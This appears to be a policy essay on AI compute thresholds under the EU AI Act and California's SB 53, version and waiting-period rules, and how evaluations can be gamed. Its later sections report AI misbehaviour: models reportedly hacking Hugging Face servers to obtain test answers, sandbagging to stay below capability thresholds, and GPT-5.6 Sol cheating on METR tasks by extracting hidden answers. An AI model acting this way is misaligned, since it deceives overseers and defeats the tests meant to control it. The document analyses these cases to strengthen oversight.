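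The cautious number is based on an assumed saving of 76%, a figure that comes from an image model. The highest saving cited for a language model is about 60%, and several are between 20% and 50%. These experiments mostly used models from the generation of BERT and GPT-2, thousands of times smaller than today's largest. They show that expansion works, but not how much compute it would save near 10²⁶.

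### Spending more at the time of use

A developer can also train a smaller model and use more compute for each answer. No existing compute threshold counts this extra compute. One method is to have the model attempt a problem many times and keep the best attempt.

Pistillo and Villalobos assume that a model trained with 10²⁴ operations normally uses about 10¹¹ operations for inference. They estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times as much inference compute can replace roughly a hundredfold increase in training compute. The model might therefore perform like one trained with 10²⁶ operations if it used 10¹⁴ for inference. The gains usually level off after that, except in mathematics and coding, where they continue for several more orders of magnitude.

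These numbers come mostly from experiments on tasks where repeated attempts help. On one mathematics benchmark, ten times as many attempts helped about as much as five times more training compute. On a coding benchmark, a thousandfold increase in inference compute helped more than a hundredfold increase in training compute. In both fields, it is often possible to check which attempt is right. Extra inference probably substitutes less well for training on tasks where the best answer is hard to identify.

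Pistillo and Villalobos would convert the excess inference into an equivalent amount of training compute and add it to the total. In the example above, the model's total would become 10²⁶ and pass the European threshold. (They use 10¹⁵ operations in their own example and describe this as three orders of magnitude above 10¹¹, but it is four.)

They also doubt that many developers would find this worthwhile, because every use requires the extra compute again. Producing one token normally takes roughly 10¹¹ operations, so a thousandfold increase adds about 10¹⁴ per finished token. After about a trillion tokens, the added compute would equal the 10²⁶ operations saved in training. A popular chatbot could produce that many tokens fairly quickly. Someone who wants a few very good answers to difficult questions might never do so, and some of the most dangerous uses of AI are presumably of this kind.

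### Epoch AI's objection to adding up compute

The usual method adds pre-training compute to post-training compute, as though an operation were worth the same in either stage. Epoch AI's objection is that it isn't. If a formula for capability existed, it would look more like this:

capability depends on w₁C₁ + w₂C₂ + w₃C₃ + …

Each C is the compute spent on one activity, and each w is how much that activity helps. Nobody knows the weights, and they probably depend on one another, since reasoning training works much better on a strong base model.

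This mattered less when the EU was drafting the AI Act, because pre-training then made up 90 to 99% of training compute. By 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the compute for reasoning training was growing about tenfold every three to five months, against four to five times a year for pre-training. (Growth like that has to slow once reasoning training takes up most of a developer's budget.)

Some activities that improve a model don't appear in the compute count. The quality of a reward model's scoring affects what the main model learns, and laboratories also use models to select and improve training data. For the Chinese model Kimi K2, developers used models to generate practice environments with tools, tasks and marking schemes. Even a rule that counts synthetic data, as the EU's does, may not clearly cover all of this. Once a model is in use, connecting it to web search or a coding environment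 can make it far more capable without further training.

Google DeepMind is subject to these rules, so its policy writers have an interest in how governments count compute. But in their critique they don't ask governments to abandon thresholds. They accept that the strongest abilities will probably keep appearing where developers spend the most, and they recommend combining compute with better evaluations and perhaps with rules for whole organisations. They also argue that raising or lowering the threshold is probably not enough, because training methods keep changing.

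### Claude models below 10²⁶

In December 2026, Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that most of the Claude models the company released that year had used less than 10²⁶ FLOP. If so, a threshold that three states set to identify frontier models did not cover most of that year's releases from a leading frontier developer.

McCandlish gave no totals and no counting method. A model at 9.5 × 10²⁵ and one at 10²⁵ would both fit his description, and a model just below 10²⁶ might exceed it if the count included synthetic data. He also said only "most", so the largest models may have exceeded 10²⁶. If one did, Anthropic would be a frontier developer under SB 53, but its smaller models would still fall outside the duties that apply only to frontier models.

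The disclosure is evidence of under-coverage but not of evasion, since nothing in it suggests that Anthropic chose any model's size to stay below the threshold. Smaller models are cheaper to run and respond faster, which is enough to explain why a company would make them. A company trying to evade the threshold would also be unlikely to announce that its products weren't covered. However, a company that wanted the threshold lowered might have reason to stress this, which is another reason to want the actual totals.

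Heim and Koessler respond to worries about circumvention by arguing that cutting compute usually cuts capability, and that the threshold is only a first filter before closer testing. The first point still seems right if the training method stays the same. But the four routes change how much capability a given amount of compute can produce, so a threshold chosen in 2023 can become too high without anyone trying to avoid it.

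The 2026 evidence supports the second half less well. A first filter can catch too many models without much harm, because later tests will clear the harmless ones. Missing many dangerous models is more serious, because the state laws provide no second test for a model below the line, though the European Commission can designate such a model individually. McCandlish's statement suggests that the American filter now misses many models below 10²⁶ that somebody ought to test, though it doesn't prove that those models were dangerous.

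### The Hugging Face breach and the California review

McCandlish also cited a California review that reportedly found that the 10²⁶ threshold had excluded incidents such as the Hugging Face breach. In that breach, OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face's servers in July 2026 while trying to get the answers to a test. A California State Assembly committee analysis quotes a report that two models, one of them unreleased, carried out 17,600 hacking actions between 9 and 13 July.

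The review is probably *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, a report by California's Government Operations Agency, with advice from an expert group. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announced it in November. The report's main recommendations include state safety standards for all AI companies, independent testing throughout development, and power to order an emergency shutdown.

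*California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) also reported that SB 53 had not covered the breach. It is less clear whether the compute threshold was the reason. McCandlish's figures concern Claude, but the models in the breach belonged to OpenAI. SB 53 also defines a critical safety incident narrowly. For example, a loss of control over a model counts if it causes death or bodily injury, which a break-in at a software company normally would not. On that reading, the breach could have fallen outside the reporting duty even if both models had used 10²⁷ operations.

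The recommendations fit this explanation at least as well as the one about compute. According to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*, the experts want the state to expand incident reporting and shorten the deadline for critical incidents from 15 days to 48 hours. They would also require developers to disclose how much compute they use to automate AI development, which the present threshold doesn't single out. Lowering the compute threshold without changing the definition of an incident might have made no difference in July.

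The yearly review of the threshold itself is a separate process. The California Department of Technology stopped accepting public comments for the first review at the end of May 2026, before both the breach and McCandlish's disclosure.

### Should the line be 10²⁵?

Anthropic's case for a lower threshold starts from the models that the present one misses. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) that transparency laws and similar measures were "not enough", although they had seemed to be all that was possible. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he argued that whether people lose control of a model depends partly on whether its developer is willing, or required, to hold it back when something looks wrong. A law can require this only for the models it covers, so if most new Claude models are below 10²⁶, a duty that starts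 there leaves Anthropic to decide whether to hold most of them back.

David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected to the proposed 10²⁵ cutoff on 30 November. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports his argument that the cutoff would be about 100 times below the roughly 10²⁷ operations associated with leading models. It would therefore cover developers of much less capable systems. Large laboratories can afford the fixed costs of compliance more easily than small firms, so a rule that Anthropic supports could protect the company from competitors.

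The figure of 10²⁷ doesn't necessarily contradict McCandlish, because the largest models from several companies could be near 10²⁷ while most Claude releases were below 10²⁶. The choice of comparison matters, though, since 10²⁵ looks very low next to the largest models but much more reasonable next to what a leading company released in 2026.

Sacks is right that the costs would fall unevenly, and Anthropic's commercial interest is a good reason to check its arguments. How much the costs matter depends on which duties start at 10²⁵ operations. Pistillo and Villalobos used an estimate of about $100 million for a training run of 10²⁶ operations, so a run of 10²⁵ would cost around $10 million at the same prices. Few hobbyists spend that much, but a start-up might, and the price of compute keeps falling. Lawmakers could require a short report and some basic tests at 10²⁵ and reserve annual audits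 for companies with large revenues, as SB 53 does with its heavier duties. Developers that sell in the EU already face a 10²⁵ threshold there, so some of the work would not be new to them.

A threshold of 10²⁵ would also be harder to stay under by reusing models. Pistillo and Villalobos proposed the same number for reused models in the United States, but this threshold would apply to all models, so regulators wouldn't have to establish how each one was made. The drawback is that it would also cover ordinary models that saved no compute. If training methods keep improving, 10²⁵ will eventually have the same problem as 10²⁶.

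### Has any developer been caught doing this?

The evidence here doesn't show that any developer arranged its training to stay under a legal threshold. Pistillo and Villalobos describe all four loopholes as potential and report no case of a company using one to avoid a rule. Epoch AI shows that the techniques are common, but attributes their use to performance and cost. Meta, for example, distilled its smaller Llama 4 models from a larger one. Smaller models are faster and cheaper to run, so developers have reason to make them even without a legal threshold.

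A developer that did have the threshold in mind could also give that ordinary explanation. From the outside, a model that finishes at 9 × 10²⁵ operations after distillation looks the same whether the developer wanted a cheap product or a total below 10²⁶.

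## When does a changed model start a new record?

Developers keep changing a model after its first training run. They fine-tune it, fix faults and sell the result under a new version number, and other companies do the same with models they didn't build. A threshold rule needs a test for whether the result is still the old model or a new one.

Whether a developer wants a changed model to count as new might depend on the rule. Under a compute threshold, the developer might want a new record because its count starts at zero. If the law requires tests or a report for every new model, the developer would rather call the changed model an update, so that the old tests still cover it. A definition of "new model" that prevents one kind of gaming can therefore make the other easier.

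### The European Commission's two tests

The Commission applies different tests depending on who changes the model. If the company that built it makes the change, all development from the large pre-training run onwards stays in one record. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) notes that this includes fine-tuning the model for a specialised purpose. A provider could double the model's original compute, and the addition would still count towards the same model's total.

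A downstream modifier is a person or company that changes a model someone else built. It becomes a provider with its own duties if it makes a "significant change" to the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The European Commission judges this case by case, but generally presumes a significant change when the modification uses more than one third of the original model's training compute, according to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025). The Commission's *General FAQ* says modifiers become providers only in "exceptional circumstances", so most companies that fine-tune a model don't become providers.

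Slaughter and May's *Long-awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* calls the one-third figure an indicative criterion. The Commission could therefore treat a modification that used less compute as a significant change, for example if a short round of fine-tuning gave a model a dangerous capability.

Orrick notes that the final guidelines explicitly limit the one-third test to downstream modifiers. If the test also applied to the original provider, that provider could restart its own count with one long stage of extra training.

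Modifiers often don't know how much compute the original model took, because many developers don't publish the number. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 27* gives fallback values for a modifier that neither knows nor can estimate the figure. If the original model poses systemic risk, the modifier uses a third of 10²⁵ operations, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴. For other general-purpose models, the modifier uses a third of 10²³, or about 3.3 × 10²².

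A modifier that becomes a provider usually has to cover only the added compute and data in its documentation, training data summary and copyright policy, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*. But if the original model poses systemic risk, the modifier must meet all the systemic-risk duties, including notifying the Commission. This gives modifiers of the largest models a strong reason to stay below the one-third compute threshold.

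### Three modifiers in a row

Suppose a provider trains a model with 3 × 10²⁵ operations. Three other companies then modify it in turn, each starting from the previous version and using 0.9 × 10²⁵ operations. None of the three reaches one third of the original compute, which is 1 × 10²⁵.

| Modifier | Its change as a share of the original | Its change as a share of the version it received | All changes so far as a share of the original |
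|---|---|---|---|
| First | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| Second | 30% | 23% | 60% |
| Third | 30% | 19% | 90% |

The European Commission's (2025) guidelines compare "the modification" with "the original model" and contain no instruction to add up changes by different modifiers. On that reading, none of the three modifiers becomes a provider under the one-third test, even though the final model was trained with 5.7 × 10²⁵ operations in total, 90% more than the original.

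The guidelines don't cover chains like this one, so it isn't completely clear which model is the "original" for the second modifier. It's probably the first model, because the first modifier's change was too small to create a new one. Every change here is below a third either way. The choice would matter if the second modifier had used 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is 37% of the first model's compute but only 28% of the compute used for the version it received.

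If the Commission added the changes together, the second modifier would pass one third, at a total of 1.8 × 10²⁵. This seems harsh if the companies are unrelated, because the second modifier did no more than the first and might not know what the first did. Combining the changes seems more reasonable if one company controls all three modifiers, or if a single modifier makes all three changes. A company that planned one modification of 2.7 × 10²⁵ and ran it in three stages would struggle to explain why each stage was a separate modification.

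The original provider doesn't have to count the extra training either, unless the modifiers acted on its behalf. No provider's record includes the 2.7 × 10²⁵ operations. The Commission could still decide, case by case, that one of the changes was significant, but it would first need to know about the chain. Companies that don't think they are providers have no reason to notify it.

The result also depends on whether the modifiers can estimate the original compute. If they can't, the fallback value applies. Each modifier's 9 × 10²⁴ operations is 2.7 times that value, so all three would become providers of systemic-risk models. A modifier is therefore better off with an estimate than without one, and a high estimate is better still. If the true figure were 30% below the estimate of 3 × 10²⁵, a third of it would be 0.7 × 10²⁵, and every modifier in the chain would exceed that threshold.

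### What counts as "substantially modified" in California?

SB 53 also requires a transparency report when a developer deploys "a substantially modified version" of an existing frontier model. The law doesn't define that phrase, but it requires each large frontier developer to explain in its published safety framework how it decides whether a modification is substantial enough to require a new report.

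Large developers therefore write this part of the rule themselves. They have to follow what they publish and could face a penalty for ignoring their own test, but they could choose a test that compares each version only with the one before. If a company counted a gain of 10% on some measure as substantial, ten successive updates of 5% would never require a report, though together they would raise the score by about 63%. Smaller frontier developers don't have to explain how they decide when a report is due.

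### Similar models under the EU Code of Practice

Providers can voluntarily sign the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) to show how they comply with the AI Act. Its safety and security chapter lets signatories do less work on a model that is "similarly safe or safer" compared with a reference model. For example, they can skip independent external evaluation.

The new model qualifies only if the signatory foresees no materially different way for it to cause harm. It must score no higher than the reference model on relevant quick benchmarks, apart from a negligible margin, and the two must have no known difference that could be expected to raise the risk. The reference model must either have been on the market before the chapter came out or have gone through the full risk assessment.

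This last condition should limit gradual drift. Suppose a signatory fully assesses model A, then releases model B with a shortened assessment on the grounds that it is similar to A. If the signatory wants to release model C without a full assessment, it should compare C with A, because B was never fully assessed. A signatory might argue that B's shortened assessment was enough to make B a reference model, so that each new model would need to resemble only the one before. That reading would defeat much of the condition's purpose, and the Code would be clearer if it expressly ruled it out.

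### When do companies test a model again?

The leading developers' own safety frameworks used to include numerical triggers for new evaluations. The triggers used *effective compute*, which is training compute adjusted for improvements in training methods. If a new method gets the same result from half the operations, each operation counts double.

| Developer | Earlier trigger | Later trigger |
|---|---|---|
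| Anthropic | Four times the effective compute, or three months of other improvements, later six (2023 and 2024) | Risk reports every three to six months (February 2026) |
| OpenAI | More than twice the effective compute (2023) | A new frontier model, an update with an unexpectedly large gain, or a change in deployment that makes the old report inapplicable (April 2025) |
| Google DeepMind | Six times the effective compute, or three months of fine-tuning progress (2024) | A new frontier model, or a later version with meaningful new capabilities or a material gain in performance (September 2025) |

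How well a numerical trigger works depends on which earlier model a new version is compared with. Suppose each new version has 2.5 times the effective compute of the last. If a developer compares each version with its immediate predecessor, no version reaches a fourfold increase. Anthropic's 2024 policy instead used the last model to have had a comprehensive assessment as its baseline. Under that rule, the second new version would be at 6.25 times the baseline and would need a full assessment. The policy also had a time limit, so small improvements couldn't build up indefinitely without a new test.

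The newer triggers are more flexible, with good reason. Epoch AI's figures on reasoning training showed that a model can improve a great deal with little extra compute, so a fourfold trigger could miss an important change. But the newer wording leaves more to the developer's judgement. Google DeepMind decides what counts as a "material" gain, and OpenAI decides how large a gain it expected. A long series of modest updates could fall short of both triggers without anyone intending to avoid an evaluation. Anthropic's periodic reports are harder to avoid because they don't depend on any single update being large.

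Companies are also starting to assess models before release. Anthropic now assesses risks when it trains models and uses them internally, according to the Greek technology site Infocom. This matters for version rules because Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) reports that, until recently, outside evaluators often saw only the final checkpoint, shortly before public release. A checkpoint is a copy of a model's weights saved at one point in training. Apollo Research, which does outside evaluations itself, argues that testing only the final checkpoint could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

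### Small changes to medical software

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has dealt with a similar problem in medical devices for years. Many AI devices reach the American market through 510(k) clearance, in which the manufacturer shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on sale. A later change needs a new clearance if it could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, or is a major change to what the device is for. For smaller changes, the manufacturer records why no new clearance is needed and goes ahead.

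Under the FDA's 2017 guidance on software changes, a manufacturer should compare each updated device with the version the FDA most recently cleared, counting all changes since then. Suppose a program that looks for tumours in X-rays gets three updates, each of which makes it slightly more likely to miss a small tumour. If the three together could significantly affect safety, the manufacturer needs a new clearance at the third update, even though that update alone would not have required one.

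Frequent clearances would be a poor fit for software that a manufacturer retrains regularly. Since December 2022, the law has let manufacturers ask the FDA to approve a *predetermined change control plan*, which describes changes in advance. Under the FDA's 2024 guidance for AI devices, the plan should describe the changes, explain how the manufacturer will develop and test them, and assess their risks and benefits, including their combined effect. A manufacturer that stays within the plan doesn't need a new clearance for each change. Another company that uses the device as the comparison for its own product has to use the version from before any changes under the plan.

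The FDA's method prevents a manufacturer from gradually moving its own baseline, but only until the next clearance, when the newly cleared version becomes the baseline. The method works partly because the same manufacturer usually makes all the changes and has the records. To make a cumulative comparison in the chain of three AI modifiers, each company would have to find out what the others had done.

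### Is a preview a release?

A developer can also delay a duty by giving a public version a label that suggests it's unfinished. In March 2025, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public as an "experimental" model without a model card, which describes a model's abilities and safety tests. Google told TechCrunch that it hadn't published a card because the release was experimental, that it would publish one when the model became generally available, and that it had already tested the model's safety. Google published a card in April, but critics thought it gave too little detail.

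That August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google DeepMind of breaking safety commitments it made at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul. Google replied that it was meeting its commitments and that its models, including Gemini 2.5, underwent rigorous safety checks, some by outside testers. The complaint was mainly that people outside the company were already using the model but couldn't see the test results, though Google may well have tested it properly.

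OpenAI faced a similar complaint in April 2025, when it released GPT-4.1 without a system card, its version of a model card. The company told TechCrunch that GPT-4.1 wouldn't get one because it was "not a frontier model". OpenAI relied on the model's category and Google on the stage of release, but each company chose the classification that decided whether it had to publish anything.

Neither dispute proves that a developer picked a label to avoid a duty. Early releases help developers find faults, and a smaller upgrade may not need the same documents as a flagship model. Both releases also came before SB 53 took effect. Under that law, a developer deploys a model when it makes it available to third parties for use, so calling a release a "preview" does not by itself change whether the model has been deployed. The law makes an exception for access given mainly to develop or evaluate the model.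 A developer could properly rely on this exception for a small group of testers, but would struggle to justify applying it to millions of ordinary users.

### Amodei's proposed waiting period

The newest version rule under discussion, which Dario Amodei proposed on 30 November 2026, would make a developer wait before using a new model internally to help build later ones. The wait would apply to a frontier model with "significantly greater capabilities". It would initially last 60 to 90 days, and a government agency could extend it substantially. Lifland (2026) quotes the passage in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*.

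The purpose is to slow *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI models help build better models, which help build even better ones. Amodei describes this as a spectrum. At one end, a model writes code that filters training data, as models at Anthropic already do. At the other, models build their own successors without human involvement or understanding. He believes this isn't possible yet but may be soon.

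Anthropic itself plans to try a shorter wait of 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier. During that time, it won't use the model for research on making future models more capable, according to CNA's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that the company may lengthen the wait over time.

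Even the longer wait might not slow progress by much. Lifland of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay full automation of AI research by about two months, and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. A 14-day wait would delay them by about two and four weeks respectively. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, calculate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37. They used the AI Futures Project's model too, so their estimate isn't an independent check. They say the delays are this short because research continues during the wait with the best model already in use, which is only slightly worse than the new one.

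Lifland got those numbers by assuming that the wait applies to every incremental improvement, an assumption he calls generous. Amodei's wording covers only models with significantly greater capabilities, so the actual delay could be smaller if developers improve their models in many small steps.

Anthropic's trial also exempts work on alignment, security and safety. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical newsletter article by a software developer, objects that Anthropic itself draws the line between this work and capabilities research, and that nobody outside the company checks the 14 days or which jobs used the new model. The line is hard to draw because some work falls on both sides of it. A tool that finds errors in training data, for example, might make the next model both safer and more capable, and a company could describe the work either way. A voluntary trial can teach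 Anthropic how the rule works in practice, but it isn't good evidence that the same rule would work on a company that wanted to avoid it.

### Which version starts the clock?

A model doesn't appear all at once, so a waiting period needs a starting event. Suppose a developer finishes pre-training on 1 January 2027 and saves a usable checkpoint. It then continues with reinforcement learning until 1 April, and releases the model to the public on 1 May. With a 60-day wait, the developer could first use the finished model for AI research on these dates:

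| Starting event | Finished model available for AI research |
|---|---|
| First usable checkpoint | 1 April |
| End of training | 31 May |
| Public release | 30 June |

Starting the wait at the first checkpoint would make the rule almost useless in this case. The wait would end on 2 March, while the model was still in training, so the developer could use the finished version on the day it was ready. A developer could even save an early, weak checkpoint just to start the wait.

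Anthropic counts from the end of training, which avoids this problem but requires somebody to decide when training has ended. A developer could declare a model finished, wait out the period, then train it further and treat the result as a minor update. A rule that restricts only the 14 days after training would also, if read literally, let a developer use an unfinished checkpoint the day before training ends.

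annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, proposes a separate wait for each checkpoint. The developer would send an auditor a hash, a short code that identifies the exact weights, and could not use that checkpoint for anything except safety testing until a fixed number of days had passed. The wait would start at 10 days and might rise to 90. In the example, with a 60-day wait, the January checkpoint would be available from 2 March and the finished model from 31 May. The developer could keep training a checkpoint's weights while it waited, because annawang worries that a ban on further training would encourage developers to submit fewer checkpoints for testing.

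Separate waits would be a nuisance for harmless changes, so annawang applies them only to model families that are substantially more capable than the last model to complete its wait. The choice of baseline matters here too, because small improvements add up. Suppose "substantially" means a 10% gain, and a developer makes five improvements of 8% each. If it compares each version with the one before, it never has to wait, even though the final version is 47% better than the original. If it compares each version with the last model that completed a wait, it has to wait after the second improvement, when the total gain reaches nearly 17%. The proposal would also penalise a developer that wrongly claimed its model was exempt. In an emergency, the auditor could approve early use of a particular checkpoint, for example if a patched model was needed to stop a harmful one.

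*Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) describes another way the wait could depend on capability, in which a developer may use either models of a certain age or models no more capable than those it had trained that long ago. The difference matters when a developer retrains an old model. Under a three-month lag, a three-month-old model with two weeks of new reinforcement learning might pass an age test if its age were counted from pre-training, but it would fail the capability test if the new training had made it better than anything the developer had three months ago. However, a capability test needs trustworthy measurements, while an age test needs little more than a reliable date.

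Some critics would count from public release instead. Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, would require a developer to offer a model to the public for at least 90 days before using it to build a successor. In the example, the developer could not use the model this way until 30 July. Patel argues that a model too dangerous for the public is too dangerous for building more powerful models. Brinton, in *If it's not safe for the public*, makes a similar proposal and estimates that Anthropic's internal models were on average about five points ahead of its public ones on a capability index between February and September 2026.

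A public release is easier for outsiders to verify than the end of a training run. But Patel would let the public version refuse to do advanced AI research, and gives the example of using Anthropic's Mythos internally only if Fable is also available to the public. The regulator would have to decide how similar the two versions must be. A developer could release a weaker version, wait 90 days, and claim that the wait also covered a stronger one. It would also have a reason to call even a limited preview a public release, since the wait would then end sooner.

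## Can repeated or withdrawn tests change an evaluation result?

A developer that can call a changed model new can also test it afresh. But extra tests can benefit a developer even if the model hasn't changed, because most evaluations involve some luck. Models usually generate text partly at random, so the same model can pass a test once and fail it the next time.

Suppose a system should fail a test, but passes any single attempt with probability p. If the attempts are independent, the probability that it passes at least once in k attempts is

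1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If a system has probability p of passing each attempt, and the attempts are independent, its chance of failing all k attempts is (1 − p)ᵏ. With p = 0.2 and k = 5, that chance is about 33%, so the system passes at least once 67% of the time. Ten attempts raise this to 89% and twenty to 99%. Real attempts are often less independent. A system that fails because it lacks a necessary fact will probably fail again for the same reason, so a fifth attempt raises its chance of passing by much less than the formula implies.

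Repeating a test is good practice if the developer reports every result. *Do Repetitions Matter* (2025) found that a second run removed about 83% of the cases in which a single run had ranked models in the wrong order. One pass in five attempts describes a system better than a single attempt does, but the result is misleading if the developer publishes only the pass.

The same thing happens with scores. If a model's scores vary around its true level in a bell curve, the best of 10 is on average about 1.5 standard deviations too high, and the best of 27 about 2. (The standard deviation measures how widely the scores vary.)

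### When a developer wants a low score

Developers want high scores on capability leaderboards because these attract customers and investors. On a test for dangerous capabilities, such as help with cyberattacks, a developer may prefer a low score, because a high one can mean extra safeguards or a delayed release. The developer could run the test five times and report the lowest score. The formula would then apply with "pass" meaning a score below the danger level.

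A developer could also get a reassuring result by testing too little. If a model gives dangerous help in 2% of attempts, the chance of seeing this at least once is 2% with a single attempt and 87% with 100. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) found that models looked uniformly safe when researchers sampled only a few answers, but repeated sampling revealed failures. Limiting attempts, though sensible for a leaderboard, could therefore be harmful in a safety test.

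The model itself might also keep its score down, which researchers call *sandbagging*. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), models in some experiments scored lower than usual after being told that high scores would lead to restrictions. *Emergent Strategic Reasoning Risks in AI* (2026) warns that a model able to do this could stay below regulatory capability thresholds. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (2025) compares this to the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which diesel cars detected tests and switched to a low-emission mode. Someone had programmed the cars to do this, whereas a developer might not know that its model was sandbagging.

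More attempts don't help much if the model underperforms on all of them. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) tested a statistical check for answers inconsistent with a model's estimated ability, such as failing easy questions while getting hard ones right. The check detected models that researchers had prompted to underperform selectively. It was less effective when a model underperformed evenly, because its answers resembled those of an ordinary weaker model.

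### Baidu and the ImageNet challenge

The ImageNet challenge was an image recognition competition. Teams sent their software's answers to a server, which scored them against hidden labels. The rules allowed two submissions a week. In May 2015, ImageNet (2015) announced that one group had used several accounts to get around the limit.

In June, a second notice from ImageNet (2015) identified the group as a team from the Chinese technology company Baidu. The team had used at least 30 accounts to make at least 200 submissions between 28 November 2014 and 13 May 2015, including more than 40 in five days in March. The limit allowed each team about 48 submissions over the whole period.

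The Register (2015) reported that Baidu had claimed a record error rate of 4.58%, only slightly below Google's 4.8% and Microsoft's 4.94%. The organisers explained that extra submissions let a team pick the luckiest of several nearly identical systems and choose its research methods by looking at test results, which could give its later systems an advantage too. They therefore asked Baidu to stay out of the challenge for 12 months. They said they couldn't review any team's results, and they gave no estimate of how much the extra tests had helped.

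The Baidu team apologised for exceeding the weekly limit, called it a mistake and added a note to its research paper. Baidu held an internal inquiry and dismissed Ren Wu, the scientist who had signed the apology. Wu then told AIwire (2015) that "we didn't break any rules" and that the cheating allegation was baseless, which is hard to reconcile with the apology.

The organisers promised to monitor the server more closely, but neither notice announced a new rule. The limit was meant to apply to each team, but the server apparently enforced it for each account, so one team got around it by splitting its work among 30 accounts.

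### Private tests on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, is a website where users type a question, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. A statistical method turns the votes into scores, giving more credit for beating a strong model than a weak one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined about two million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025.

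*The Leaderboard Illusion* found that some companies had tested many variants of a model privately and then published only the score they preferred. Meta had 27 private variants on the main leaderboard shortly before it released Llama 4, and another 16 on a leaderboard for models that handle images. Google had 10 on the main leaderboard, and academic laboratories had none. The paper's later conference version adds that the provider with 27 variants made one model public, and that model took second place. These counts may contain errors, because the researchers identified private models partly by asking the models which company had made them, as TechCrunch pointed out.

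To see how much a second attempt could help, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

LMArena, the organisation behind the leaderboard, disputed much of this. Its *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* argued that the scores of the identical copies were within each other's margins of error. That's correct, since each margin was around 20 points. But a provider that publishes only the higher of two scores can still gain several places from this random variation.

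LMArena's stronger objection was that the size of the gain in the researchers' simulation depended on how much variation they had assumed. The paper's summary gives a gain of about 100 points in the best score from testing 10 variants, while its main text gives about 50 from testing 20. Those figures can't both describe the same family of models, because testing more variants can't lower the expected best score. LMArena's own estimate was about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and it expected even this to disappear as users cast new votes.

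New votes reduce the bias gradually if the old ones still count. Adding 3,000 new votes to 3,000 old ones would roughly halve an 11-point error, while discarding the old votes would remove it at once. Arena can choose to restart a count. Its *Leaderboard Changelog* records that in July 2026 Arena recalculated Claude Fable 5's scores on four leaderboards using only votes from 1 July onwards.

LMArena also argued that any substantial gain must come from a better model, and that helping providers find their best model is useful. This is reasonable if the company releases the model that users tested. Meta entered a special version of its Llama 4 Maverick model, but this was unclear to users. LMArena wrote that Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised this version to appeal to human voters (quoted in Willison, 2025). LMArena added the public version separately and updated its policies.

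Singh and colleagues also thought that only some companies knew they could test many variants. LMArena replied that its policy had been public since March 2024 and that any provider could submit as many as its capacity allowed. It had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models in early 2025, two to three times as many as OpenAI or xAI. Most of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, as the paper disclosed. By LMArena's account, Meta's private tests followed the rules, unlike the Baidu submissions.

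After the dispute, LMArena promised that if a provider had tested more than 10 models in parallel, it would mark a model's score as provisional until the model had received 2,000 fresh votes. LMArena's *Leaderboard Policy* (2025), dated September, already included a "preliminary" label for scores based on pre-release votes. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) requires a provider that wants an early place on the leaderboard to confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. If the two differ, Arena removes the model until it can retest it.

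Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to go further by permanently publishing every score, including those of private variants, and limiting each provider to, for example, three variants at a time. By late October 2026, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* still allowed providers to test several variants privately and to withdraw an unreleased model. The changelog records no cap between April and October. Arena does refuse to stop a test of a public model once it has begun, but that doesn't cover private tests. LMArena's *Celebrating Community Impact* counted more than 300 of these pre-release tests, alongside more than 400 public models.

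### Three results for GPT-5.6 Sol

Even when evaluators publish every run, the result can depend on how they score the runs. METR, which tests frontier models, measures a model's *50% time horizon*. This is the length of task that the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person.

In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. The model had a higher detected cheating rate than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. In one task, for example, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR calculated the time horizon in three ways:

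| Treatment of cheating runs | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Outside the range the tests can measure reliably |

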